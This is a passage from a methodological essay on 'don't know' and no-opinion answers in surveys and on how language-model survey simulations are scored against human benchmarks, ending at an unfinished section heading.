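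Krosnick and colleagues used nine experiments from three household surveys to find out who chose the no-opinion option. It attracted people with little education and people who put little effort into answering. People also chose it more often later in the survey and when they answered in secret rather than to an interviewer.

Some of this evidence against filters is weaker than the rest. Less educated people may choose "don't know" because they know less about the issue. People who answer in secret may be making less effort, as the satisficing account implies, but they may also find it easier to admit that they have no opinion. The increase in "don't know" answers towards the end of the survey is stronger evidence against filters, because people get tired during an interview but don't lose their opinions.

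Krosnick and colleagues also found that when a no-opinion option was offered, the remaining answers were neither steadier over time nor more responsive to changes in the question that ought to matter. Both improvements would be expected if the option mostly removed people who would otherwise guess. McClendon and Alwin (1993), in *No-Opinion Filters and Attitude Measurement Reliability*, compared filtered and unfiltered questions in two telephone surveys in the Akron, Ohio, area and found that the filtered questions were no more reliable.

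How much these results matter depends on how large an improvement one should expect. In the earlier yes/no example, 70 percent of people give the same answer twice, which would happen if 40 in 100 had a fixed opinion and the other 60 tossed coins. A filter that removed 20 of the coin-tossers would raise that share to 75 percent, because 40 of the remaining 80 people would have a fixed opinion. A filter that removed 20 people regardless of whether they had an opinion would leave it at 70 percent.

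A study would need about 1,250 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference, so a smaller one could easily miss a useful filter. Still, the finding fits the courts question. If floaters mostly answer like everyone else, removing them shouldn't make the remaining answers much steadier.

Converse's data also suggest that answers are still quite unstable after filtering. The Michigan interviewers told people that "we don't expect everyone to have an opinion about all of these", and in 1960 they asked on each issue whether the respondent had an opinion. The answers that got past the filter were still so unstable that Converse concluded most of them did not reflect real opinions.

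Mikael Gilljam and Donald Granberg's *Should We Take Don't Know for an Answer?* (1993) examined three questions about nuclear power in a Swedish survey. The first offered a way to say "don't know", and 15 percent took it. The two later questions did not, and only 3 and 4 percent failed to answer them, so most of the people who had said "don't know" gave an opinion later. Their answers to the two later questions were more consistent with each other than guesses would be, but less consistent than other respondents' answers.

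A don't-know answer doesn't prove that someone has no opinion. Some people who give this answer lean one way but aren't sure enough to say so when they can choose "don't know" instead. Whether the survey should count such a leaning depends on what the results are for. It could help predict a referendum vote, but it would be misleading as evidence that the person had already made up their mind.

People may also learn to say "no" to a filter to avoid the extra questions that a "yes" can lead to. *Assessing the Mechanisms of Misreporting to Filter Questions in Surveys* describes earlier experiments in which people said "yes" more often if all the filters came before the follow-up questions. Researchers usually took this to mean that people otherwise learn to shorten the interview, although the paper questions that interpretation. The evidence from the Dutch panel was mixed. The rate of "no"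 answers fell early in the survey, but people with no "don't know" option on the main questions used the filter more towards the end.

### Where the middle option fits

If a survey offers only a middle option or only "don't know", that one answer will attract both people who are torn between two sides and people who have no view.

In the Michigan interviews, people could answer "not sure, it depends", and interviewers recorded "no opinion" separately. Smith calculates that among those who took neither side in 1956, on average about 60 percent had no opinion, 34 percent said it depended, and the rest gave an unclear "don't know". In 1960, the share who said it depended was 41 percent.

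Surveys that don't make this distinction record a similar mixture of answers as "don't know". In a national survey on wind energy, interviewers noted what people meant by "don't know", and 45 percent of the don't-know answers came from people who were undecided between the options. Treating every don't-know answer as a missing opinion would misclassify nearly half of them.

"No opinion" and "it depends" answers also come from different parts of the public. On seven questions in the Michigan panel, Smith found that less educated people said they had no opinion 3.6 times as often as better educated people, a gap of 12 points. The better educated were slightly more likely to say that it depended. Merging the two answers therefore combines groups that differ in education as well as in their opinions.

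In an October 2010 web survey of 663 adults in North Carolina, Cobb and Nance (2011), in *The Consequences of Measuring Non-Attitudes about Foreign Trade Preferences*, asked whether people favoured more regional free trade agreements. They offered a "neutral" answer but no "don't know", and 51 percent chose neutral, including about three-quarters of those who said they never thought about trade. Many of the neutral answers therefore probably came from people with no opinion, although some people who rarely think about trade may really be indifferent to it.

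Opponents of the agreements slightly outnumbered supporters at first, but after the survey pressed the neutral respondents to choose a side, a majority of the sample was in favour. Among people who thought about trade often or a lot, opponents outnumbered supporters by about two to one.

Cobb and Nance conclude that pressing people without opinions produced an artificial majority. They have good evidence that pressing changed the result, since they recorded the same people's answers before and after. Their evidence that the new answers didn't reflect real opinions is weaker. They point out that almost seven in ten of those who leaned towards free trade agreements planned to vote for Elaine Marshall, the Senate candidate who opposed such agreements. But Marshall was also the Democrat, and people could have had a sincere view on trade and still chosen her for her party or some other reason.

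The floaters on the trade question, unlike those on the courts question, changed which side was ahead. A researcher can't assume that people who answer only when pressed will divide the way the rest of the public does, or that they will split evenly.

### When the people who decline lean the other way

Dropping the people who decline is harmless if they would have answered like everyone else. Otherwise it creates a bias, whose size follows from a short calculation. Let *r* be the share who answer, *p*A the support among them, and *p*N the support that the others would express if they gave their leaning. Then:

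True support = r × pA + (1 − r) × pN  
Error from dropping non-answers = pA − true support = (1 − r) × (pA − pN)

In the invented harbour fee example, half the public answers, and 60 percent of those who answer favour the change. If only 40 percent of the silent half leaned towards it, support in the whole public would be 50 percent, and dropping the silent half would overstate support by 0.5 × 20, or 10 points. If the silent half had no leaning at all, *p*N would have no meaning and the formula would not apply.

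Adam Berinsky argues that on some issues the people who decline to answer lean in a particular direction. In *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999), he studied support in 1992 for government efforts to integrate schools. He concluded that some opponents said "don't know" because they thought their view was socially unacceptable. Polls that left them out therefore overstated support for integration.

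The answers don't reveal these hidden opinions, so Berinsky estimated them with a selection model. Such a model estimates which characteristics make people likely to answer and which make them likely to support the policy, and it allows for unmeasured influences on both. If people who are unlikely to answer also tend to oppose the policy, the model's estimate of opposition will be higher for those who didn't answer than for those who did.

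The result depends on assumptions about people whose opinions the survey never recorded. Berinsky therefore applied the method to polls taken before the 1989 New York City mayoral election, in which David Dinkins, who was Black, faced Rudy Giuliani, who was white. The corrected figures were closer to the actual vote than the raw polls were. This outside check supports the method, but choosing between two well-known candidates is not much like answering a policy question on which people may have no view.

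In *Silent Voices* (2002), Berinsky found a different reason for silence on social welfare. Poorer people tended to support more generous programmes, but they found it harder to turn their interests and values into answers to policy questions. Because they declined to answer more often, the published results gave too much weight to opponents of a larger welfare state. Here, a researcher who dropped non-answers to keep only "real opinions" would remove these people's political interests from the results along with the noise.

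The Dutch experiment may seem to contradict this. Van de Maat found that the leading side was the same in all seven versions and concluded that answers were missing at random. In every version, for instance, 72 to 80 percent of those who answered opposed leaving the euro and going back to the guilder.

But the plain "don't know" option removed only 8 percent of answers on average, so even a considerable bias would have been hard to see. By the formula above, if the people who declined differed from the others by 20 points, dropping them would have shifted the result by only 1.6 points. On the pension question, where 30 percent declined, the same difference would have shifted it by 6 points. The format made little difference to who led on these questions in this panel, but the experiment can't rule out the kind of bias Berinsky describes.

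The same experiment also shows why it matters to include non-answers in published results. In every version of the question, a majority of those who answered opposed the Netherlands actively helping Libya establish a democratic regime. When the total included people who declined to answer, opponents fell below half in all four versions with a filter. A headline could therefore describe the same public as opposed to involvement or as having no majority for either side.

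### Matching the format to the purpose

A survey meant to show how many people have a view should offer everyone a "don't know" option and a separate middle option, and report the results for both. Effortmark, in its *Book review* (2011) of Schuman and Presser's work, recommends offering "don't know" to everyone when a survey wants informed opinion. Some people who choose "don't know" will lean one way or be in a hurry, so the measured share of people with an opinion depends on the question format, and the report should give the exact wording.

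A full filter is most useful for a remote or technical subject, where many people would otherwise answer based only on its name. The filter should ask about the specific issue, so "Do you have an opinion on Libya?" is a poor filter for a question about whether Libya will become a democracy.

If the aim is to predict what people will do when they have to choose, as in a referendum, it makes more sense to accept "don't know" when someone volunteers it but not to offer it as an option. This keeps people with a weak leaning in the data. A follow-up question on how strongly they feel then lets the analyst examine them separately, which isn't possible if a filter has already removed them.

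A strict forced choice is harder to justify as the only format. It records a side for people who have no view and for people who don't want to reveal theirs, and these answers can't be identified in the data. None of the formats solves the problem of socially unacceptable opinions. Adding "don't know" lets people hide such opinions, and removing it may lead them to state the acceptable view instead.

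For a new survey, the most informative design is often a split ballot, which offers "don't know" to a random half of the sample. If people without a view on the harbour fee picked sides at random when they weren't offered "don't know", comparing the two halves would show 500 floaters per 1,000 people, divided evenly between the two sides. Anyone who later put the question to a language model would know which human figures came from which format.

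## Setting the human benchmark and scoring a model against it

A researcher who has human figures from a known question format can measure how close a model comes to them, usually by distribution matching. This means working out what share of people chose each answer, doing the same for the model, and calculating a distance between the two sets of shares. Don't-know answers can drop out at any of these steps, and the final score won't show it.

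Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for later work. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew surveys of US adults. It compared nine models' answers with those of the US public as a whole and of 60 demographic groups. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared one model's answers with those of people in many countries, using GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey.

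### Turning answers into shares

For a question *q*, Santurkar and colleagues calculate the human answer distribution as:

D(q) = Σ w(h) × F(h, q), summed over all respondents h

F(h, q) is the answer that person h chose, and w(h) is that person's weight. Survey organisations give more weight to people from groups that are underrepresented in the sample. The weights add up to 1.

Durmus and colleagues use plain counts instead. For each country, they divide the number of people who chose an option by the number who answered the question. A researcher who copies this formula has to decide whether to count "don't know" as an answer.

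Survey weights affect the don't-know share because some groups say "don't know" more often than others. In an invented sample of 800 graduates and 200 non-graduates, 10 percent of the graduates and 30 percent of the non-graduates say "don't know". The unweighted don't-know share is 14 percent. If graduates make up 40 percent of the population, the weighted share is 22 percent.

Both studies take the model's shares from the probabilities it assigns to the letters of the answer options. Other ways of getting an answer distribution from a model can give different results. For instance, *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) finds that a model can describe a distribution correctly and still fail to reproduce it when it answers as one respondent at a time.

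### Measuring the distance

The simplest distance is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the human and model shares of each answer. It doesn't depend on the order of the answers. Suppose everyone in a survey says "a great deal" on a four-point scale that ends with "not at all". A model that always answers "a fair amount" and a model that always answers "not at all" are then both 100 percentage points away from the survey result.

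Santurkar and colleagues wanted the nearer answer to count as nearer, so they used the Wasserstein distance (WD), also called the earth-mover's distance. They number the options from 1 to N and work out the least movement that would turn one distribution into the other, where moving everyone by one option costs 1. The alignment score is the average over all questions of:

1 − WD / (N − 1)

In the example, "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. "Not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

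Durmus and colleagues used 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. This compares each distribution with the average of the two, using the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution stands in for another:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(o) × log [P(o) / Q(o)], summed over all options o  
M = (P + Q) / 2  
JS distance = √[½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)]

With logarithms to base 2, the distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. It ignores order, so "a fair amount" and "not at all" would again be equally wrong, but "don't know" can be included as one more option without needing a position on a scale.

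The Wasserstein distance is still in use. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, applied a normalised version to 84 policy questions from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 US adults. They also compared the averages and standard deviations of the answers, to separate errors about the typical view from errors about how much people differ. When GPT-4o-mini played individual people, its answers varied much less than real people's. All three measures treat the answers as points on a scale, and "don't know" has no position on that scale.

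### Where the missing answers go

Santurkar and colleagues leave "Refused" out when they measure the distance between human and model answers, because it has no place in the order of the answer options. They rescale the model's probabilities for the other options so they add up to 100 percent, and compare refusal rates separately. People refused 1.5 percent of the time, and the models refused between 1.75 and 21 percent of the time.

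Reporting the two rates is good practice, but they are hard to compare. In an online survey, people mostly refuse by leaving a question blank, whereas the model's prompt lists "Refused" as a lettered answer. Six of the nine models refused 13 to 21 percent of the time. A model that picked letters at random would choose "Refused" 20 percent of the time on a question with four other answers, so these rates may not reflect any tendency to decline.

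OpinionQA has another rule for hedging answers at the end of a list. If the options are "very good", "very bad" and "neither good nor bad", they count as 1, 2 and 1.5. This suits a middle option, but the examples given for the rule are "neither" and "about the same", so it is unclear whether it also covers "not sure". One question, on whether white people may darken their skin for a Halloween costume, has options running from "always acceptable" to "never acceptable", followed by "not sure". Both possible scores for "not sure" misrepresent a person without a view. If the rule applies, the answer counts as 2.5, halfway between "sometimes" and "rarely acceptable". Otherwise it counts as 5, one step beyond "never acceptable".

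Many questions in GlobalOpinionQA list "DK/Refused" as an ordinary option, so it counts towards the distance like any other answer. Others, such as one on whether the economic problems of Greece and Italy threaten the respondent's country, list only substantive options.

The prompt also makes "don't know" less likely because it ends with the start of a reply about which option the model would select if it had to. When asked how satisfied it was with democracy in "our country", the model chose "somewhat satisfied", although "Don't know/Refused" was on the list. It then added that it was an AI and didn't really have opinions on the matter. A score based on the chosen letter would record only "somewhat satisfied".

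More recent studies often drop missing answers. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* compares simulated Americans with 5,441 participants in the 2020 ANES on ten questions. Because it excludes "don't know" and "refused", the human samples are about 10 percent smaller than the simulated ones, though the loss ranges from 0.3 to 13.7 percent depending on the question. The human data are also unweighted, so the benchmark represents the study's sample rather than the US adult population.

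The exclusion works question by question, which is better than removing everyone with any missing answer. If each of ten questions had no answer from a tenth of the sample, and the gaps were unrelated, only 35 percent of the sample would have answered all ten. But with question-by-question exclusion, each question's results describe a slightly different part of the public.

Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten commercial models with 50,116 people from the European Social Survey. They score each person's agreement with a model on each question as:

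1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of answer options

The formula needs an answer from both. Most questions had few missing answers, and people answered 45.4 of the 47 on average. But 14.9 percent gave no position on the left-right scale, and 13.2 percent didn't say how often they thought women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment. Wightman and colleagues did not adjust for missing answers, on the grounds that there were so few.

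Both questions then dropped out of the main analysis for a different reason: at least one model had refused them in all 20 runs. This rule removed eight questions in total, including the four with the most missing human answers, so the main scores come from questions that both people and models answer readily. Removing the eight questions lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.607 to 0.581 but barely changed Claude Opus 4.7's.

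The survey's own answer codes can also distort the benchmark. Pew's "no answer" category combines skipped questions with "don't know" answers given by phone. A researcher who keeps "not sure" but drops "no answer" may therefore keep some people without an opinion and drop others just because of how they took the survey.

### Three simulations of the harbour fee

The table scores three simulations of the harbour fee poll against the human figures, along with a random answerer that chooses each of the three options equally often. Distances are total variation, in percentage points.

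| | Favour | Oppose | Don't know | Distance, don't know dropped | Distance, don't know kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30 | 20 | 50 | – | – |
| Simulation A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Simulation B | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation C | 33 | 17 | 50 | 6 | 3 |
| Random answerer | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 10 | 16.7 |

If "don't know" is dropped, the human benchmark becomes 60 to 40. Simulation A matches it exactly, and Simulation C is off by 6 points because its 33 to 17 split becomes 66 to 34. If "don't know" is kept, A's distance from the benchmark is ½ × (30 + 20 + 50) = 50 points, and C's is ½ × (3 + 3 + 0) = 3 points. Keeping "don't know" therefore changes A's score from perfect to worse than the random answerer's.

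Using a different distance measure doesn't remove the problem. By the GlobalOpinionQA formula, Simulation A's similarity to the public is 1.00 with "don't know" dropped and 0.44 with it kept. Simulation C scores 0.95 with it dropped and 0.96 with it kept.

Placing "don't know" halfway between "favour" and "oppose" and using the Wasserstein distance treats people who have never heard of harbour fees as moderates. A simulation that gave all of them a neutral opinion would score no worse for it. This method also halves the distance for Simulation A, from 50 points to 25.

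### Separating the two kinds of error

A single distance doesn't show whether a simulation is wrong about how many people have an opinion or about what those opinions are. The KL divergence can be split into exactly these two parts. Let *r* be the opinion-holding rate among people and *s* the rate in the simulation. Let *p*ᵢ and *m*ᵢ be the shares of option *i* in the two conditional splits. Among all people, the share who choose option *i* is then *r* × *p*ᵢ, and in the simulation it is *s* × *m*ᵢ. With "don't know" as one more option, the divergence is:

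KL = (1 − r) log [(1 − r) / (1 − s)] + Σ r pᵢ log [r pᵢ / (s mᵢ)]

The last logarithm equals log (r / s) + log (pᵢ / mᵢ). Since the *p*ᵢ add up to 1, the terms with log (r / s) add up to r log (r / s), which gives:

Opinion-holding part = (1 − r) log [(1 − r) / (1 − s)] + r log (r / s)  
Conditional-split part = r × Σ pᵢ log (pᵢ / mᵢ)  
KL = opinion-holding part + conditional-split part

The conditional-split part is multiplied by *r* because an error in the split affects only the people who have an opinion. If only 5 percent of the public has one, even a badly wrong split adds little to the total.

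For Simulation C, the opinion-holding part is 0 and the conditional-split part is about 0.006 (with logarithms to base 2). For Simulation A, the conditional-split part is 0 and the opinion-holding part is infinite, because A gives no probability to an answer that half of the people chose. If A answered "don't know" 1 percent of the time, the total would be 2.3, and at 0.1 percent it would be 4.0, though the difference between those rates is trivial for most purposes. The KL divergence is useful for showing that the two errors are separate, but this sensitivity to small probabilities makes it a poor main score. The square of the Jensen-Shannon distance splits in a similar way and is always finite.

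A report can simply give two figures for each question:

| | Error in opinion-holding rate (points) | Distance between conditional splits (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation A | +50 | 0 |
| Simulation B | 0 | 0 |
| Simulation C | 0 | 6 |
| Random answerer | +17 | 10 |

This also avoids having to place no-opinion answers on an ordered scale. The Wasserstein distance can be used for the conditional split because every answer in it has a position, and the opinion-holding rate doesn't require a scale. Model refusals must still be counted separately.

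A researcher should average the absolute errors in the opinion-holding rate across questions. Otherwise, a simulation that overstates the rate by 20 points on one question and understates it by 20 on another will have an average error of zero. The researcher should also report how many people the conditional split is based on. In a simple random sample of 1,000 people, if half have an opinion, a 60 percent share among them has a margin of error of about 4 points. If only a tenth have an opinion, the margin is nearly 10 points.

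A simulation with no error in either column may still give the don't-know answers to the wrong people, which scores for single questions can't detect. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* checks whether simulated respondents' full sets of answers cover the variety found among real respondents. In its main tests, every model did worse than a baseline that draws the answer to each question independently.

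### Comparing the model with a random answerer

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, show why such tables should include a random answerer. They asked 43 models 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey, covering facts such as sex, health insurance and income.

The models tended to pick particular letters, especially "A", regardless of the answer beside them. To remove this effect, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. Models without instruction training then gave almost the same probability to every answer on every question. The probabilities from instruction-trained models varied more, but on average every model's answers were closer to a uniform distribution, with equal shares for all answers, than to those of the US population or any state.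 GPT-4 came closest to the human data, but it was closer to the population than to the uniform distribution on only 6 of the 25 questions.

If a model's answers are close to uniform, it will seem most aligned with whichever group has the most evenly spread answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found this pattern in both the census data and the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. In OpinionQA, models without instruction training best matched people with low incomes, moderates, Protestants and Catholics, while people over 65 and widowed people were among the groups that models matched poorly. Compared with other groups of the same kind, the well-matched groups had the most even answers, and the over-65s and the widowed had the least even. The scores may therefore reflect how evenly each group's answers are spread more than whose opinions the models learned.

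Nonattitudes can produce the same effect. Suppose that in two groups, 80 percent of those with an opinion favour a policy. Everyone in the first group has an opinion, but half of the second group has none and picks sides at random. The recorded answers then split 80 to 20 in the first group and 65 to 35 in the second. A model that answers 50 to 50 is 30 points from the first group and 15 from the second, so it looks twice as close to the second group even though the real opinions in both are the same.

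A flat distribution of answers is ambiguous in human surveys too. A 50–50 split may come from two groups with firm, opposing views, from people who see both sides and waver, or from people who have never thought about the matter and guess. Interviewing the same people again can identify those with firm views, but separating those who waver from those who guess requires offering both a middle option and "don't know", or asking people for their reasons.

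The models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested are now several generations old. Instruction training brought the larger ones' answers closer to the census. Some models err in the opposite direction, and their answers vary too little. In OpinionQA, text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99 percent of its probability on one option. In the European study, the models gave the same answer in every run on 15 to 77 percent of the questions they answered.

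A second baseline, which always gives the same answer, is also useful. If people spread evenly over a five-point scale, a model that always picks the midpoint scores 0.76 by the formula of Wightman and colleagues, while one that always picks an end scores 0.60. Claude Opus 4.7 and Mistral Large, which both tended to choose the midpoint, had the highest overall scores in that study, at 0.746 and 0.717. The researchers checked whether people's tendency to give extreme or moderate answers explained the differences between groups. They concluded that it didn't explain the main patterns but might contribute to them, especially for these two models.

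Human groups are a stricter benchmark. In OpinionQA, each of the 60 demographic groups was closer to the whole public than any of the nine models was.

The random answerer also gives a baseline for the don't-know rate. It picks "don't know" 33 percent of the time when a question has three options, including "don't know", and 17 percent of the time when it has six. A simulation with a rate near these figures may only be spreading its answers evenly across the options. A better test is whether its don't-know rate rises and falls with the human rate from question to question.

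### Recorded answers or held opinions

All of these scores treat the recorded human answers as the truth. But some of those answers are guesses, and some people who say "don't know" lean toward one side. A researcher could instead try to score the simulation against the opinions people really hold.

In the harbour fee example, a poll without a "don't know" option would record 55 to 45. A simulation that returned those figures, guesses included, would get a perfect score, while one that returned the 60 to 40 split among people who held an opinion would be 5 points off.

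For a firm that wants to predict a poll, that perfect score is deserved, because the poll will include the guesses too. Recorded answers are also useful because anyone can check them, but they depend on the question format, so the same simulation could score well against the plain version of the courts question and poorly against the filtered one.

Held opinions are closer to what a government or a company usually wants to know. But nobody can observe them directly, and estimates depend on assumptions about why people change their answers. Suppose a share *f* of the public holds an opinion and the rest split evenly when pressed. If *x* is the recorded support, support among those with an opinion is:

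[x − (1 − f) / 2] / f

With *x* at 55 percent, the result is 55 percent if everyone has an opinion, 60 percent if half do, and 62.5 percent if 40 percent do. Panel data may fit all of these values of *f*, as in the earlier yes/no example, so a researcher free to choose *f* could pick the benchmark that makes the simulation look best. The assumption of an even split can also fail, as it did for the people who gave an opinion on the courts only when the question had no filter.

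Recorded answers are therefore the better main benchmark, provided that the people and the model had the same options. If the prompt has no "don't know" option, the human data should come from a question without one. Data from a question that offered "don't know", with those answers dropped, is a fair substitute only if the people who chose it would otherwise have split like everyone else. Researchers can then report a range of estimates for held opinions alongside the main score. For the harbour fee, a simulation that gives 60 percent misses the recorded 55 percent but falls within the range of 55 to 62.5 percent, so the poll can't show that the simulation is wrong about the people who have an opinion.

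## Asking a model so that it can say it has no opinion

If the human survey offered "don't know", the prompt should list it too. Even then, the answer can be lost when the model's output is converted into the data file. It can also appear too often, because models sometimes pick an extra option when another one would fit.

### Four ways to read an answer

Suppose a prompt describes a retired nurse and includes a question about the harbour fee, with the options "favour", "oppose" and "don't know". The model assigns these answers probabilities of 40, 25 and 35 percent.

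A researcher who reads the next-token probabilities records all three figures, so "don't know" keeps its 35 percent. This works only if each answer starts with a different token. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the token "Don", which stands for Donald Trump in a question about the 2016 election. If the question also offered "Don't know", the same token could begin either answer. Putting a letter in front of each answer avoids this, although many models favour certain letters. OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most likely tokens, so an unlikely "don't know" may get no figure.

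With repeated sampling, the researcher has the model answer the question many times and counts the answers. The counts depend on the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token. At temperature 1, the model draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and about 35 answers in 100 would be "don't know". At temperature 0, it always takes the most likely token, so all 100 would be "favour", and a silicon sample of people like the nurse would contain nobody without an opinion.

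The model can also reply in free text, which a person or a second prompt then codes. This lets it answer "it depends" or "I've never heard of it", but such replies are recorded as such only if the coding scheme has a category for them. In the version that Ahnert and colleagues tested, the same model had to sort its own reply into one of the listed answers. If the list had no "don't know", the model would have had to code a reply about never having thought of harbour fees as for or against.

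Finally, the researcher can ask the model what percentage of people would give each answer, including "don't know." The percentage of people who say "don't know" depends heavily on whether the survey offers that answer or only accepts it when people volunteer it, so the researcher should specify which in the prompt.

### How much the method matters

Ahnert and colleagues compared eight variants of these methods using 32 million simulated answers from ten open-weight models. The answers covered votes in one American and two German elections, and seven Pew questions on social and cultural change.

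Restricted choice, where the model writes one answer and software blocks anything that isn't on the list, predicted individual answers best on the three vote questions. It scored 0.24 and 0.22 higher than next-token probabilities on the German elections, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The gain was negligible on the Pew questions.

Stated percentages did best overall at matching the answer distributions of groups, such as women or the residents of one state. For this comparison, the model stated percentages separately for each described person, and the researchers averaged them. This approach cut the total variation distance by 22 and 30 percentage points in the two German surveys, but by a statistically insignificant 3 points in the American one. Letting models reason before answering did not consistently help.

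The methods also differed in how consistent the answers were when the researchers reversed the order of the options or replaced their text with letters. In the larger models, agreement between the versions was 0.27 for next-token probabilities and 0.74 for restricted choice, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Ahnert and colleagues advise against using next-token probabilities.

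These results don't show which method is best for "don't know" answers, because the study left out people with missing answers to the simulated questions. Restricted choice also forces a model that would have refused to choose one of the listed answers, so the researcher can't see the refusal in either the answers or the scores.

### Describing a public and playing its members

Nicole Meister, Carlos Guestrin and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported in 2025 that models describe the distribution of human answers better than they reproduce it by answering the questions themselves. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) examined this gap with questions from the World Values Survey. Three models were asked to state the answer percentages for each country, and the study also recorded the probabilities they assigned to the answer letters.

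The stated percentages scored 0.84 to 0.88 on the Wasserstein-based measure that OpinionQA uses, and the token probabilities scored 0.77 to 0.80. The difference came from the spread of the answers, since both methods were about equally good at finding the most common answer. People averaged 0.77 on a measure of evenness that runs from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (every answer gets an equal share). The stated percentages were slightly too even, at 0.83 to 0.87, and the token probabilities were far too concentrated, at 0.17 to 0.51.

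The two methods also gave different top answers on 37 percent of the questions. A model that predicts most people in a country would say "don't know" may still answer "agree" when prompted to respond as one of them.

Survey answers that are spread evenly across the options can inflate the score of a model's stated percentages, as they do for a random answerer. When the prompt named no country, Mongolia's answers were the second closest, among 66 countries and regions, to one model's stated percentages, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the nearly even spread of Mongolia's answers.

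The gap may partly come from how companies train chatbots. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) compared three base models, trained only to predict text, with further-trained versions. The base models were better at playing individual respondents, while the further-trained versions were generally better at stating what share of respondents would give each answer. A researcher who wants to simulate individual respondents may therefore do better with a base model, although its answers can be close to random.

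Minority answers can vanish completely when models simulate responses to multiple-answer questions. In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) asked simulated respondents to tick everything that applied to them. Three questions and up to five models gave 128 combinations of model and answer option. In 66 of them, none of up to 500 simulated respondents ticked the option. For example, 22.1 percent of real respondents in the US survey had visited an emergency room, but with two of the five models, no simulated respondent reported a visit.

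When Doudkin asked the same simulated people how likely each option was, no option came out at zero. That is partly automatic, because an average probability is above zero if even one person gives the option a small chance. The prompt had asked for answers that were "typical and plausible", which might seem to explain the missing options, but removing that phrase in one test didn't bring them back. (Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic survey panels.)

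Models are also likely to give "don't know" too rarely. On most questions, it is the most likely answer in few groups, so a model that keeps giving each person's most likely answer will rarely produce it. The study's simulation of a German survey can't confirm this, because it left "don't know" off the list of possible answers.

For the rarest third of the options, however, the probabilities were on average 4.3 points further from the human figures than the ticked answers were. If only 2 percent of people say "don't know", a model that states percentages may well give too high a figure.

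Doudkin also asked the models for the national percentages without describing any person. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 points for the ticked answers of simulated people. A model can therefore get the don't-know share right without being able to identify which people have no opinion. On three demographic groups with no published results, neither method was more accurate than repeating the national figures.

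### Do models react to formats as people do?

When a survey offers a "don't know" option, some people who would otherwise give an opinion choose it. Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested whether models show such format effects. They changed Pew questions in five ways known to affect people's answers and compared nine models' answers to the original and changed questions. The models were seven versions of Meta's Llama 2, one of them further trained by another company, and two versions of GPT-3.5. Each model answered every question 50 times at temperature 1.

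Two of the five changes concern missing opinions. In 126 pairs of questions, the second version added "don't know" to a scale that already had a middle option. In another 126, it removed the middle option.

The researchers predicted that adding a "don't know" option would draw answers away from the middle option. This prediction is narrower than Schuman and Presser's idea of floating, which also includes people who move to "don't know" from one of the sides. The middle option lost between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points in five of the models, did not change significantly in three, and gained 11.9 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

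The five models that moved in the expected direction are weak evidence of human-like behaviour. A random answerer picks the middle option 20 percent of the time when there are five options and 16.7 percent of the time when there are six, so adding any sixth option would lower the middle option's share by 3.3 points. Only two of the five models showed a larger drop, and they exceeded 3.3 points by only about a point.

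The same baseline helps with the other test, which removes the middle option. People then tend to move to the mild answers on either side, but a random answerer's share of mild answers also rises, from 40 to 50 percent. The share rose significantly in six models, and in five of them it rose by 17.5 to 26.5 points, too much to come from random answering alone.

No model matched people on all five changes. Every model also reacted to typing errors, which don't change people's answers. Scrambling the letters inside words moved GPT-3.5 Turbo's middle answers by 14.8 points, more than adding "don't know" did.

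People who are unsure of their opinion are usually more easily swayed by changes in a question's format. Tjuatja and colleagues measured a model's uncertainty by how evenly its 50 answers to each question were spread. In seven of the nine models, they found no general link between uncertainty and how much the answers changed. For the question pairs that added a "don't know" option, the link was positive and significant in four models. Even so, widely spread answers are a poor sign that a model is playing someone with a weak opinion.

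The study has two limits as evidence about abstention. It compared the models with known human tendencies but did not ask people the same altered questions. And when a model gave an invalid answer, the researchers asked again until it chose a letter, so the results omit any refusals. They excluded GPT-4 because it so rarely gave a valid answer.

Later studies have mostly tested other formats. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tested five newer models, including GPT-4o, in English, German and Polish, and found that putting questions in yes/no form significantly changed the answers. In English the models leaned towards "no", whereas people tend to agree. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that some current models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Ahnert and colleagues cite further evidence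 that a missing midpoint affects models, but leave testing this to future work. Nobody appears to have repeated the "don't know" test on current models.

### When the option itself causes abstention

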